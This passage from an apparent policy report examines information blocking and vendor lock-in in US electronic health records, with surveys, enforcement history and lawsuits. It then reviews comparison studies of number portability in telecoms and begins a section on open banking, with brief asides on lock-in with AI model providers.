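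Custom configuration also kept customers dependent on vendors, because the product a customer received could differ from the one that had passed certification. MyHealth spent nearly four years trying to get data from one of the largest vendors of systems for doctors' offices. The vendor insisted that practices buy an additional product for $40,000, plus $50 to $100 a month for every clinician. After MyHealth filed a complaint with ONC, an executive revealed that a simple configuration change would release the data. By ten the next morning, three practices were sending data at no extra charge. The vendor had passed its certification test with this setting on, then turned it off in every installation. Kendrick did not name the company, but he said it still hadn't told its other customers.

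Staff training made it expensive for hospitals to switch vendors even when the vendor did nothing to obstruct them. Hospitals also had to pay again for installation, configuration, connections to older software and changes to daily routines. CEPR notes that few studies of the costs of electronic records include all these expenses. An export rule would not have removed most of them. Vendors could also make training an obstacle. One company told the Federal Trade Commission that some contracts required hospital staff to complete expensive vendor courses before they could extract the hospital's data.

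Contracts also restricted which outside products a customer could connect. Many barred customers from discussing prices and terms, and some prohibited opinions about how well the software worked. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, warned in 2012 that such clauses discouraged people from talking about safety problems. Hospitals bound by them could hardly learn from each other's bad experiences. Kendrick also told the Senate HELP Committee about a small, financially strapped hospital that dismissed its vendor because the software would not meet the 2014 certification criteria. The vendor sued for breach of contract. Several practices asked MyHealth to file complaints on their behalf because they feared their vendor would retaliate with worse service or higher fees.

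Vendors had commercial reasons to resist sharing records. Savage and colleagues point out that a vendor paid by the number of records loses revenue when a patient's record moves elsewhere, and that a large stock of records is valuable for research and analysis. The drug company Roche paid $1.9 billion in 2018 for Flatiron Health, a cancer-records company, largely for its data. A vendor with many customers could also connect them to one another and leave everyone else out. Epic's Care Everywhere network increased sharing among Epic's customers, but *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies to promote health information* finds that such networks left out many hospitals that used smaller vendors. Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts this resistance from firms with large networks.

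### Hospitals that preferred not to share

Hospitals also contributed to the problem. They had a reason to limit sharing, because patients can leave more easily when their records are easy to transfer. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* describes why a group of doctors might want to receive records from rivals without sending any back. Health systems call the loss of patients to outsiders "leakage", and by one estimate it costs them millions of dollars a year. ONC was told of software that made doctors choose a recipient from a list containing only members of the hospital's own network. Other hospitals cited the federal privacy law, HIPAA, as a reason to refuse, although it permits hospitals to share records for treatment without the patient's written consent.

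Research that ONC reviewed found that larger hospital systems were more likely to exchange records internally and less likely to exchange them with competitors. These systems may want to keep their patients, but they may also need fewer outside records.

If hospitals held back for financial reasons, a change in how they were paid might have helped. Kendrick believed that it had in Oklahoma, where insurers increasingly paid for results instead of the number of treatments. He said that hospitals and doctors had quickly become less reluctant. But nationally, *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation* found that data exchange grew at about the same rate from 2014 to 2018 whether or not hospitals took part in such payment schemes.

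A mandate that addresses vendors alone can give hospitals a perfect interface, but a hospital that wants to keep its patients will still not use it to send their records to a rival. Deployers of AI models have less of this conflict, because a hospital that moves its prompts and test cases to another model gives nothing to a competing hospital.

### How common blocking was

In December 2014, Congress asked ONC to report on the extent of information blocking and estimate how many vendors, hospitals and doctors did it. ONC delivered the report in April 2015 without the estimate. The report defined information blocking as occurring when people or organisations "knowingly and unreasonably interfere" with the exchange or use of electronic health information, which excluded accidental technical failures and restrictions that privacy law required.

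ONC received about 60 unsolicited complaints in 2014, most of them about vendors, and supplemented them with interviews, public testimony and research. It concluded that blocking was certainly happening. But it had usually heard only the accuser's side, and it lacked the contracts and cost data needed to judge whether a fee was unreasonable, partly because of the confidentiality clauses. ONC could not confirm a single case, so its report is good evidence of what kinds of obstruction customers complained about, but very weak evidence of how often they occurred.

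Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) tried to measure how often information blocking occurs through a national survey of people who led efforts to exchange records between organisations. Sixty people answered, a response rate of 57%. Healthcare Innovation's *Information Blocking is Routine and Fairly Widespread, Survey of HIEs Finds* (2017) reports that the survey ran from October 2015 to January 2016 and gives the full breakdown of results.

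| How often they engage in blocking | Record-system vendors | Hospitals and health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely | 50% | 25% |
| Occasionally | 33% | 34% |
| Rarely | 17% | 41% |

The forms of blocking that respondents most often attributed to vendors were selling products with limited interoperability (49%), charging high fees unrelated to cost (47%) and making it difficult for third parties to access standardised data (42%). The most common form among hospitals was pressing other organisations to adopt a particular record or exchange system, and 22% of respondents said that hospitals often or routinely shared information selectively to control where patients went.

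These respondents saw the problem directly, but "half" means about 30 people, and they gave impressions rather than counts of incidents. Many ran exchanges that paid vendors' fees or competed with vendors' own networks. The leading complaint is also ambiguous, because a product's limited interoperability may be due to poor engineering rather than an intention to obstruct. The survey supports the view that blocking was widespread among the organisations these people dealt with, but it cannot establish what share of failed exchanges blocking caused.

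Some experienced people doubted that information blocking was common. John Halamka, chief information officer of a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston, said of it, "I've never seen it. Find me one example." Health Data Management's *Industry leaders question prevalence of information blocking* reports similar views from others. Kendrick's hidden setting seems to be an example. But Halamka worked at a large teaching hospital, which probably had more bargaining power than a small practice in Oklahoma, so both men may have described their own experience accurately.

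### Paying for adoption before exchange worked

The subsidies may have raised fees as well as spreading the software. Brookings' *Electronic Health Record Vendors Take Patient Data Hostage* (2015) argues that vendors could charge outlandish prices because doctors paid them with federal money. A fixed payment alone doesn't explain this, since a doctor who pays a higher fee keeps less of the $44,000. The argument is more plausible when the payment depends on exchanging records. A practice that would lose $10,000 in federal money without a certain interface would pay almost $10,000 for it, even if the interface were worth only $2,000 to its patients and staff.

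The timing also weakened the government's bargaining position. In 2009 most hospitals had not yet bought a record system. If the subsidy had required systems to export records in a usable form, vendors whose products could not do so would have risked losing sales. By 2015 most hospitals had bought and configured a system and trained their staff to use it. ONC's strongest sanction was to withdraw a product's certification, but this would also have hurt the vendor's customers, who could have lost federal payments and had to buy a new system. ONC called the sanction a "blunt instrument". It could be used only against vendors, and only when a product failed the technical criteria for certification, whereas most complaints concerned fees, contracts and other business practices. Most information blocking broke no law, even in egregious cases.

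An earlier requirement might have slowed adoption, and officials could have chosen a poor standard before anyone had much experience of exchange. Cennamo and Meyers' advice to be cautious in young markets rests on a similar worry. Short of requiring a complete system of exchange in 2011, officials could have paid part of the subsidy only after a hospital had exported a sample of its records and another vendor's system had read them. This test would have caught a disabled export function before the hospital depended on the software, while leaving vendors free to design the rest of their products. Congress instead banned information blocking after the fact, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

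## What the information-blocking rules required, how they were enforced and what surveys found

The Cures Act banned information blocking in general terms and left the detail to ONC, whose rules did not apply until 5 April 2021. ONC's *Perspectives on Information Blocking* (2024) lists the conditions that must all be met for a practice to count as information blocking. The practice must be likely to interfere with access, exchange or use of the data, and it must not be required by law or covered by an exception. Whoever withholds the data must belong to a group that the Act covers and must have had a certain degree of knowledge. ONC defines interference as anything that prevents, materially discourages or otherwise inhibits access, exchange or use. Because interference only has to be likely, nobody has to prove that a record failed to arrive.

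According to Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026), the Act covers three groups: hospitals, doctors and other health care providers; developers of certified record software; and the exchanges and networks that carry records between them. Certification is voluntary, although some federal programmes require it. A software company with no certified product can therefore fall outside the ban, even if it holds many patient records. A company whose AI model writes a hospital's discharge summaries would also fall outside it in most cases.

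The Act is stricter with developers than with doctors. A developer or network is liable if it knew, or should have known, that a practice was likely to interfere with information sharing. A hospital or doctor is liable only if they knew that the practice was both unreasonable and likely to interfere. The Oklahoma vendor that switched off data sharing after its certification test would find it hard to claim ignorance today. A clinic that answers every request by fax out of habit might still have that defense, although *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) lists this habit among those most likely to draw a complaint.

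The rules also cover more data than they did at first. For the first 18 months they covered a core set, such as allergies, medicines and laboratory results. Since 6 October 2022 they have covered nearly all the electronic data that a hospital holds and uses to make decisions about a patient.

### Reasons to refuse and reasons to charge

By early 2026 ONC had written ten exceptions. Several allow data to be withheld to prevent harm, to protect privacy or security, to maintain the system, or because the request is infeasible. Another protects people who limit sharing because of legal risks over reproductive care. Others let a vendor charge fees, license its technology, or supply the data in a different manner if it cannot provide what the customer asked for. The last lets members of the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a national arrangement that links exchange networks,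 answer certain requests through TEFCA.

The fees exception matters most for lock-in, since high fees were among the most common complaints before the ban. ONC allows a fee that reflects the vendor's costs and includes a reasonable profit, but it doesn't set an amount. The Oklahoma vendor would have trouble defending its price of $40,000. In a less clear case, an investigator would need to see the vendor's accounts. ONC added in December 2025 that a vendor generally cannot rely on this exception if it makes access conditional on royalties or a share of revenue.

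The exception also does not protect a fee for using the certified export function to move a hospital's records to another vendor.

A practice that fits no exception is not automatically illegal. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), considers all the circumstances. This is fair to a vendor that made an honest mistake, but it leaves a hospital unsure whether a refusal it has received is unlawful.

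### The standard interface and the full export

ONC also used certification to require two technical functions. For everyday exchange, certified systems must offer an API built on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). This standard divides a record into small units, such as one allergy or one prescription, and defines how a program requests each one. In principle, an app that works with one certified system will work with another. Developers had to supply the API by the end of 2022. It covers core data, and apps mostly use it to read a record rather than add to it. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), an ONC final rule known as HTI-5, lists moving "beyond read-only interactions" as a future aim.

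A hospital that wants to leave its vendor needs more than core data, so developers whose certified products store patient data had to supply a full export function by the end of 2023. A user must be able to export one patient's entire record at any time without the developer's help. The function must also export all patients' records together, though this may require the developer's help.

ONC did not require a common format for the full export. Software must be able to process the files, and the developer must publish a description of their format. The FHIR API returns a penicillin allergy with a standard code, but the export might list it as local code 4471 in a table with 200 columns. The new vendor can look up the code, but someone must write and check a translation for each old system. ONC accepted this because no standard covered everything that a record system stores. A hospital's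 AI prompts and test cases would probably be easier to reuse after such an export, since they are mostly plain text.

These rules address part of Kendrick's "Hotel California" complaint about the old export requirement, which covered only patient summaries. The Cures Act also requires developers to test certified products in the settings where customers use them, though the developers design and run the tests themselves.

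It is unclear how much the function helps a hospital that changes vendors. ONC's surveys and complaint counts do not show how many hospitals have used it to change vendors, how long the move took, or how much of the data the new system could read. A hospital might instead pay a specialist firm to copy the old database, so the function could go unused even if it worked perfectly. The rule gives hospitals a legal right to their data, but there is little evidence so far that it has made changing vendors cheap.

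### Penalties and how the government used them

According to HHS OIG and ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025), OIG can fine developers, exchanges and networks up to $1 million per violation. ONC can terminate a product's certification and ban its developer from the certification programme.

Hospitals and doctors face lower Medicare payments instead of fines. A hospital loses its status as a "meaningful EHR user" and receives a smaller annual increase in its Medicare payments. A clinician scores zero in one of the categories that determine Medicare pay. Medicare can also exclude members for at least a year from its shared-savings programme, which rewards groups of health care providers for controlling costs. According to Reynolds, ONC also publishes the offender's name and address.

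The size of a fine depends on how OIG counts violations. If a vendor disabled exports for 300 clinics, the maximum fine would be $1 million if OIG counted one violation, or $300 million if it counted one per clinic. At HIMSS, a large health technology conference, ONC head Thomas Keane welcomed the uncertainty, saying that "in theory, the penalties could be quite large" (Healthcare Dive, 2026).

The government took a long time to get this far.

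| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress bans information blocking |
| 5 April 2021 | ONC's rules begin to apply |
| 1 September 2023 | OIG gains the power to fine developers, exchanges and networks |
| July 2024 | Medicare penalties for hospitals and doctors take effect |
| 4 September 2025 | OIG and ONC promise to intensify enforcement |
| 11 February 2026 | ONC announces its first letters to developers about possible violations |
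| 26 October 2026 | ONC releases HTI-5 and defers its proposed changes to the ban |

OIG could not fine anyone until almost seven years after the Act, and it cannot fine developers for anything they did in the first 29 months of the rules. Its procedure is also slow by design. According to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*, investigators first give priority to complaints that involve harm to patients, serious disruption of care, long duration, financial loss or actual knowledge. They then interview people, request documents, sometimes consult ONC, and discuss the case with the company. They send a demand for payment only after these steps, and the company can appeal it.

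ONC's February 2026 letters, which concern API performance, interoperability and possible information blocking, are part of a separate certification process. Keane said a developer can reply that it has followed the rules. If ONC disagrees, the two sides work out a corrective plan, and ONC withdraws certification only if the developer neglects the plan. Healthcare Dive called the notices the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade.

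Keane told lawmakers in March 2026 that the government had not yet imposed any penalty. Healthcare Dive's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026) reported that this was still true on 2 July. In October, Reynolds still described active enforcement as something HHS had said it would do.

Decertifying a product can still hurt the vendor's customers, as it could in 2015. Keane wants the Medicare agency to withhold incentive payments when a product loses its certification, and some of those payments go to customers. Fining the vendor avoids this, so the power to fine that OIG gained in 2023 was an improvement, at least in principle.

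The pace matters more for AI models. A hospital may keep a record system for a decade or longer, so a remedy that takes three years could still help it. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. A remedy that slow would do little for a deployer trying to export its fine-tuning examples before the service closes.

In December 2025, ONC also proposed changing the information-blocking ban itself by refining several definitions, narrowing some exceptions and abolishing the one for TEFCA. HHS announced that the same proposal would remove more than half of ONC's certification criteria. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. ONC cut 14 of 60 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It also dropped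 its requirement for AI model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

The proposed changes to the information-blocking rules are on hold. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, had objected to them and thanked ONC for allowing more time. The vendors may have had good reasons, since a badly drafted exception can penalise honest conduct, but for now they keep exceptions that ONC had proposed to narrow.

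### Lawsuits over access to records

The Cures Act does not let companies sue a vendor for information blocking, so companies that believe a vendor has shut them out rely on other laws. In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare*, a company that analyses nursing-home records complained that the record vendor had blocked its automated logins with puzzle screens that the company could not get past. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order for the vendor to stop. The judges thought the company would probably win under Maryland's unfair-competition law, because the vendor's conduct looked like information blocking and no exception seemed to cover it. The ban on information blocking therefore had some legal force before OIG had fined anyone. Alston & Bird expects more suits of this kind.

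The suits against Epic rest mainly on competition law. Particle Health, a startup that retrieves patient records for its customers, sued Epic in federal court in New York in September 2024. It alleged that Epic had used its control over records to keep Particle out of the market for software that insurers use to obtain patient records. A year later the judge dismissed some claims but let the monopolisation claims proceed. A ruling at that stage decides only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. Texas sued Epic in December 2025, accusing it of monopolising the market for record software and restricting parents' access to their children's records.

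In its defence against Particle, Epic says some of Particle's customers obtained records by falsely claiming to be treating the patients. This kind of abuse does happen. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that GuardDog Telehealth admitted improper sharing in an Epic court case, and lists a suit in which Epic accuses a health information network of misusing medical records. A vendor that restricts access may be protecting patients, its market, or both, and a court needs a good deal of evidence to tell which. Courts will face the same difficulty when AI providers refuse access on security grounds.

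### What hospitals and exchanges reported

The American Hospital Association asked hospital leaders about information blocking in four surveys. ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026) gives the share of hospitals that perceived possible blocking by each group.

| Perceived source of blocking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any group | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
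| Other health care providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Developers of certified record software | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| State, regional or local exchanges | 19% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| National networks | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The overall share fell by more than half. The share blaming developers fell by nearly half, although it first rose to 22% in 2022. The share blaming other health care providers dropped from 36% to 12% in a single year, then rose slightly after 2023. Thousands of hospitals and clinics are unlikely to have changed their habits so quickly, so part of the one-year drop probably reflects how respondents understood the question.

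Many hospitals seem to have objected to particular practices without regarding them as information blocking. In 2022, 29% of hospitals said that other health care providers often or sometimes promoted a proprietary method of exchange or shared only with preferred partners, but only 12% said that such providers engaged in possible information blocking. In 2025, 22% said that developers often or sometimes used price as an obstacle, including unreasonable fees, but only 9% said that developers engaged in possible blocking. As hospitals learned that the rules allow some fees and some refusals, they may have used the term "information blocking" less often even where vendors behaved as before.

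The figures for particular practices therefore give a better idea of how vendors changed. Between 2021 and 2025, complaints about developers' prices fell from 28% to 22%, and complaints about contract terms that discourage exchange fell from 20% to 16%. Complaints about artificial technical or procedural barriers fell from 19% to 12%, and complaints about outright refusals fell from 10% to 7%. Each fell by between a fifth and a little over a third, so there was probably some real improvement, but less than the headline figures suggest. Complaints about price, the most common in every year, showed no statistically significant change after 2023, when OIG gained the power to fine developers. The other three did fall significantly in that period.

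ONC reports samples of about 4,000 hospitals for the questions about other health care providers' practices, without a breakdown by year. It leaves out hospitals that did not answer or answered "don't know", so a percentage can change even if the same number of hospitals report blocking. For example, if 20 hospitals out of 100 report blocking, 60 report none and 20 don't know, the published figure is 25%. If the 20 that didn't know report none in the next survey and the other answers stay the same, the figure falls to 20%.

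Exchange organisations see more failed transfers than a single hospital does, and they report more information blocking. More than 90% of them reported possible blocking in 2019, and 71% did in 2025. In 2025, more than 60% said that developers sometimes or routinely hindered the flow of data, and about half said this of hospitals and health systems. The share saying that developers at least sometimes used fees to obstruct sharing fell from more than 80% to about 60%. About a third said that developers at least sometimes refused outright to share, and about a third said the same of health systems.

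These organisations blamed fewer developers in 2025 than in 2019. Among those that had experienced any blocking, the share saying that some, most or all developers hindered exchange fell from 55% to 27%. In both years, about a third of those that had experienced blocking by a developer called it routine. ONC's researchers infer that a small group of persistent offenders may now account for much of the problem, in which case a few well-chosen penalties could help a lot.

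That seems reasonable, but routine blocking could have changed even if the share stayed at a third. If the number of organisations with such experience had fallen from 90 to 60, a third would be 30 in the first year and 20 in the second. The population is also small (Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer's earlier survey reached only about 105 people in similar jobs), so a few mergers or closures could noticeably change the percentages. ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations' Experiences* cautions that the survey measures what respondents perceive as possible blocking, and that only the facts of each case can establish whether a practice was blocking.

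### Complaints to the government

Anyone can report suspected information blocking through ONC's online portal, including anonymously. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) counts 1,792 possible claims by March 2026, of which 1,407 named a health care provider and 293 named a certified developer. Mintz's *ONC Publishes Report, Commentary on Information Blocking Rule Claims Trends* (2022) explains that ONC counts any submission that might meet the definition of information blocking. ONC's analysts categorise claims based on the complainant's account, and a claim can be counted without anyone having investigated it.

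The number of claims is a poor guide to how common blocking is. ASTP (2025), as ONC then called itself, had received 1,336 possible claims by 31 August 2025, or about 25 a month since the rules began. Over the next seven months the rate was about 65 a month. By October 2026, when Reynolds put the total at 2,450, the rate had reached roughly 100 a month. The surveys showed less perceived blocking in those years. The increase in claims is most likely due to the enforcement alert of September 2025, which invited people to report blocking and explained how.

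The portal's claims are also a poor measure of lock-in, because patients filed 1,096 of the 1,792, and most of those patients were presumably trying to get their own records from a hospital or clinic. Health care providers filed 216 claims and other software developers filed 123. Exchanges and networks filed seven in five years, although most exchange organisations reported blocking in the surveys.

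Some of them may have settled disputes privately or doubted that a complaint would achieve anything, because the government had penalised nobody. Others may have feared retaliation, as several practices in Oklahoma did before the ban. ONC keeps complainants' identities confidential, but a vendor can often guess which customer has complained about a particular interface. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear least from the organisations most dependent on the vendor. The same would apply to a hospital that wanted to report its only AI provider.

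OIG can investigate all the covered groups, but ONC can review claims only against certified developers, as ONC's *Information Blocking* explains. ONC's letters can therefore address only about one claim in six.

### Whether the rules caused the decline

The share of hospitals that perceived any information blocking fell by 23 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. Fines cannot explain most of that fall, because 15 of those points came by the 2023 survey, when hospitals and doctors faced no penalties and the power to fine developers was new or not yet in effect.

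The ban could have worked without fines. Hospital lawyers may rewrite policies as soon as a rule applies. Developers also had to supply the FHIR API by the end of 2022 to keep their certification. Vendors may also respond to criticism alone. Epic dropped its message fees in 2015, before Congress banned information blocking.

The surveys cannot separate these effects from changes that would have happened anyway. The rules applied to the whole country at once, so there are no exempt hospitals to compare against. The hospital series began in the year the rules took effect, so it has no earlier baseline. The exchange survey has a 2019 baseline, but a single earlier figure does not show whether complaints were already falling. They may well have been, since electronic exchange was growing before 2021.

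The growth of national networks is another possible cause. TEFCA had carried nearly 500 million records by February 2026, and *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reported rapid growth in June. A hospital that automatically receives most outside records has fewer chances to be refused one. TEFCA began operating in December 2023, so it cannot explain the earlier decline, although older networks might. TEFCA is also partly a result of the Cures Act, in which Congress told ONC to support such a framework. If TEFCA explains the later decline, the Act contributed to it, but the ban on information blocking may not have.

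If ONC named the developers that received the February 2026 letters, researchers could run a better test. They could compare complaints from those developers' customers with complaints from other hospitals, before and after the letters.

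## Comparison studies of interoperability and portability in health care, telephones and banking

A survey can show that complaints fell after a rule took effect, but not how many there would have been without the rule. A comparison study estimates this number using people or organisations that the change did not reach. Suppose two hospitals adopt compatible record systems, and the average bill for the patients they share then rises from $70,000 to $71,000. If the average bill rose from $70,000 to $74,000 at similar pairs of hospitals whose systems stayed incompatible, compatibility appears to have saved $3,000 per patient. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change.

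An event study repeats the calculation for each year before and after the change, counting from the year each pair became compatible, so year zero might be 2009 for one pair and 2014 for another. If the estimates for the years before the change are close to zero, the two groups were moving together, which makes the assumption more believable. The estimates for later years show whether the effect appears at once, grows or fades. Even a good event study can mislead if something else, such as a merger, tends to happen at the same time as the change.

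### Hospitals that came to share a vendor

When a hospital moves to a new record vendor, it becomes more compatible with the neighbours that already use that vendor. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) uses such moves to estimate how compatibility affects patients. Sharing a vendor is a reasonable proxy for compatibility. In a 2022 survey cited in the paper, 38% of primary care doctors found outside information very easy to use when it came from an organisation with the same vendor, compared with 8% when the vendor was different.

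They combined two national surveys of hospitals' record systems with Medicare claims, mostly from 2005 to 2017, and followed two groups of patients. Transferred patients leave one hospital and enter another on the same or the next day, and are often very ill. Referred patients go to a hospital for a service, such as a scan, because a doctor based at another hospital sent them. The pairs of interest, 11% of the total, began with different vendors and came to share one exactly once. The comparison pairs, 64% of the total, never shared a vendor. In simplified form, the main equation is

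Y = β × S + pair effect + year effect + patient characteristics + error

Y is an outcome, such as a patient's charges at the receiving hospital. S is 1 if the two hospitals have the same vendor that year and 0 if they don't. The pair effect controls for anything about the two hospitals that doesn't change over time, such as the distance between them, and the year effect controls for national trends. β is then the estimated effect of sharing a vendor.

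| Outcome at or after the receiving hospital | Transferred patients | Referred patients |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 3.7% lower | No significant change |
| Medical images | 2.1% lower | No significant change |
| Medical tests | No significant change | 2.8% lower |
| Later hospital admission | No significant change (30 days) | 11.3% lower (60 days) |

Half of the eight outcomes changed, all in the direction expected from better access to records. Charges fell by about $2,800 per transferred patient, but charges are what a hospital bills, and Medicare usually pays much less. Admissions of referred patients fell by 11.3%, which is only about a third of a percentage point because few referred patients were admitted. The two outcomes that improved for referred patients had also fallen slightly some years before the hospitals shared a vendor, though they were stable in the two years just before.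 The effects were largest for high-risk patients and at receiving hospitals with higher death rates, where a missing record could plausibly do the most harm.

Sharing a vendor also changed where patients went. Transfers between the two hospitals rose by 8% and referrals by about 10%, with the clearest increases among pairs that both ended up with Epic. Hospitals that changed vendor did not send out more patients in total, so the extra patients would otherwise have gone to other hospitals. Dix and colleagues found no effect on patient flow when a vendor change did not give a pair a common vendor, which makes it less likely that general disruption from changing vendors explains the result.

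Diverting patients to hospitals that share a vendor helps them only if those hospitals are good. Patients' outcomes improved when their hospital switched to a vendor that better local hospitals used, and worsened when it switched to one that worse hospitals used. Doctors may be choosing a hospital because it can read the patient's record, even when another would give better care.

These benefits give a hospital a reason to buy whatever its neighbours have. Among hospitals that changed vendor once, 39% moved to the most common vendor in their local market. Epic's share of hospital beds rose from less than 5% in 2005 to nearly 50% in 2019. Health Data Management's *Hospitals using the same EHR developer more likely to share patients* reports that, in research on 3,076 hospitals, a developer's dominance in a market significantly influenced hospitals' choice of system. The popular vendor may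 have the better product, so these figures don't prove that compatibility drove the choice. But hospitals kept choosing the popular vendor even at great expense. One Montana hospital with about 120 beds spent $25 million on moving to Epic in 2023.

In *Costs of Technological Frictions*, an update of the same study, Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2026) modeled hospitals' choices to estimate the total benefit of perfect compatibility. By 2019 the country had achieved 34% of it. Better technology accounted for 70% of that progress, and the other 30% came from hospitals' choice of vendors, which concentrated the market. Hospitals that adopted Epic where it was already common captured most of the gains. If every hospital used Epic, the country would get 61% of the possible benefit, but the model leaves out what a monopolist might charge. A minimum standard for exchange between vendors might bring similar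 gains without the concentration.

No law made these hospitals compatible, so the study measures the value of compatibility but doesn't show whether a mandate would produce it. The study covers the exchange of records between hospitals and provides little evidence on how easily a hospital can leave its vendor.

### Keeping a phone number

Studies of number portability come closer to testing a mandate. Before portability, customers who changed phone companies lost their number and had to give everyone a new one. Singapore introduced full portability for mobile phones in 1997, and other countries followed at different times, so researchers can compare early adopters with late ones.

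One of the cleanest comparisons involves American toll-free numbers, which businesses pay for so that customers can call them free. *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* examines AT&T's business contracts before and after these numbers became portable. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2009) reports the result as a 4.4% fall in prices. Prices showed no such change on contracts without toll-free service, so a general fall in phone prices is an unlikely explanation. Prices also fell more on large contracts, whose holders had probably found it harder to switch providers.

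Most European countries introduced mobile number portability because the European Commission required it, so they were less likely to have timed it to suit their own markets. In *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013) studied 47 operators in 15 countries from 1999 to 2006. They estimate that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% and benefited consumers by at least 2.15 euros per person per quarter.

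Transfer speed seems to matter a good deal. Lyons compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006 and found that portability lowered prices, after about a year, where operators had to complete a transfer within five days. It had no detectable effect where they were allowed longer. Lyons had to use official deadlines because few countries published actual transfer times, and regulators that set short deadlines may be stricter in other ways too. However, experience within Britain supports the finding. Transfers there initially took 25 days on average, and only 12% of residential customers who changed operator kept their number. After the average fell to five days, 18% did. The share among businesses rose from about half to 80%.

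Colombia later cut its deadline for transferring a mobile number between operators from three working days to one. Baldrich, Serrano and Riascos (2023), in *Evaluación expost de la Resolución CRC 5929 de 2020*, found that more customers then moved their numbers, and that market concentration in mobile calls fell by 10%. The results for mobile internet were mixed, and both markets remained highly concentrated. The regulator was evaluating its own rule, and the new deadline took effect in July 2020, during the pandemic, when phone use was changing for other reasons.

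American evidence on prices is weaker because portability began in all the major markets at once, in November 2003, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) compares advertised prices in the 11 months before portability with those in the seven months after. Prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract, but by only 2.1% when the researchers dropped a few months at the edges of the period. Some of the fall may also have had other causes. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* reports that prices fell by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes and by $8 a month for the largest plans. This fits the toll-free result, since heavy phone users presumably lose more by giving up their number.

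In the American study, AT&T had the lowest-rated network and Verizon had the highest-rated one. They cut prices by almost the same percentage, but AT&T's average market share then fell by 4.2 percentage points while Verizon's rose by 1.3. Before portability, many customers seem to have put up with poor reception to keep their numbers. Cingular's agreement to buy AT&T's wireless business in February 2004 may also have unsettled some customers, so portability probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that people will leave a bad service when switching becomes easier, as the safety argument for AI mandates assumes.

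Other studies found that portability had no effect on prices or raised them. Lyons describes research on South Korea in which portability lowered switching costs by more than 35% and more people changed operator, but prices merely continued their earlier decline. The largest study, *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022), followed 563 operators in 178 countries from 2000 to 2017. It found that portability raised the average price by 16% and operators' profits by about $47 million a quarter. The price of prepaid service, which most customers start with, rose by 16%, while the price of monthly contracts barely changed.

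Their explanation is that operators had sold prepaid service cheaply, hoping to move customers to expensive contracts, much like the early discount in the two-year example of switching costs. Once those customers could take their numbers to another operator, the low price was no longer worth offering. The average price rose significantly only where a few firms dominated the market for contracts.

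Different price measures may explain part of the disagreement. Abolfathi and colleagues use revenue per customer, whereas Lyons uses revenue per minute of calls. If a customer pays $10 for 100 minutes one year and $12 for 200 minutes the next, revenue per customer rises 20% while revenue per minute falls 40%. This could explain the conflict only if use grew faster in countries with portability than elsewhere. The studies also cover different customers. Chen and colleagues left out prepaid plans, where Abolfathi and colleagues found the increase. On balance, fast portability probably lowered prices by roughly 2% to 5% in the richer markets with many contract customers, but we should not assume it would do the same everywhere.

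The effect on concentration also varies. *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* (2025) finds that concentration rose when measured by subscribers and fell when measured by data traffic. Operators there moved more customers onto contracts, which partly replaced the old barrier to leaving with a new one. Abolfathi and colleagues cite a study of wireless portability in which large firms responded with discriminatory pricing and the market became more concentrated.

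Portability can also go almost unused. In the Philippines, mobile number portability is free, and operators must complete a transfer within 48 hours. But *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)* (Olivo, Flores and Bañez, 2025) found that applications in roughly the first three years amounted to 0.05% of registered numbers, and more than 99% of the system's capacity stood idle. In the paper's survey, 80% of respondents were not familiar with the law. A joint venture of the three operators runs the system, and customers must first get a code from the operator they are leaving. In the United States, by contrast, the regulator publicised the right, and a transfer normally took two or three hours.

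### Sharing bank data without leaving the bank

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other banks and fintechs, which are technology companies that offer financial services. A customer might connect a budgeting app to a current account, or let a new lender see two years of income and spending. Customers can do either without leaving their bank, so open banking is partly an alternative to switching.

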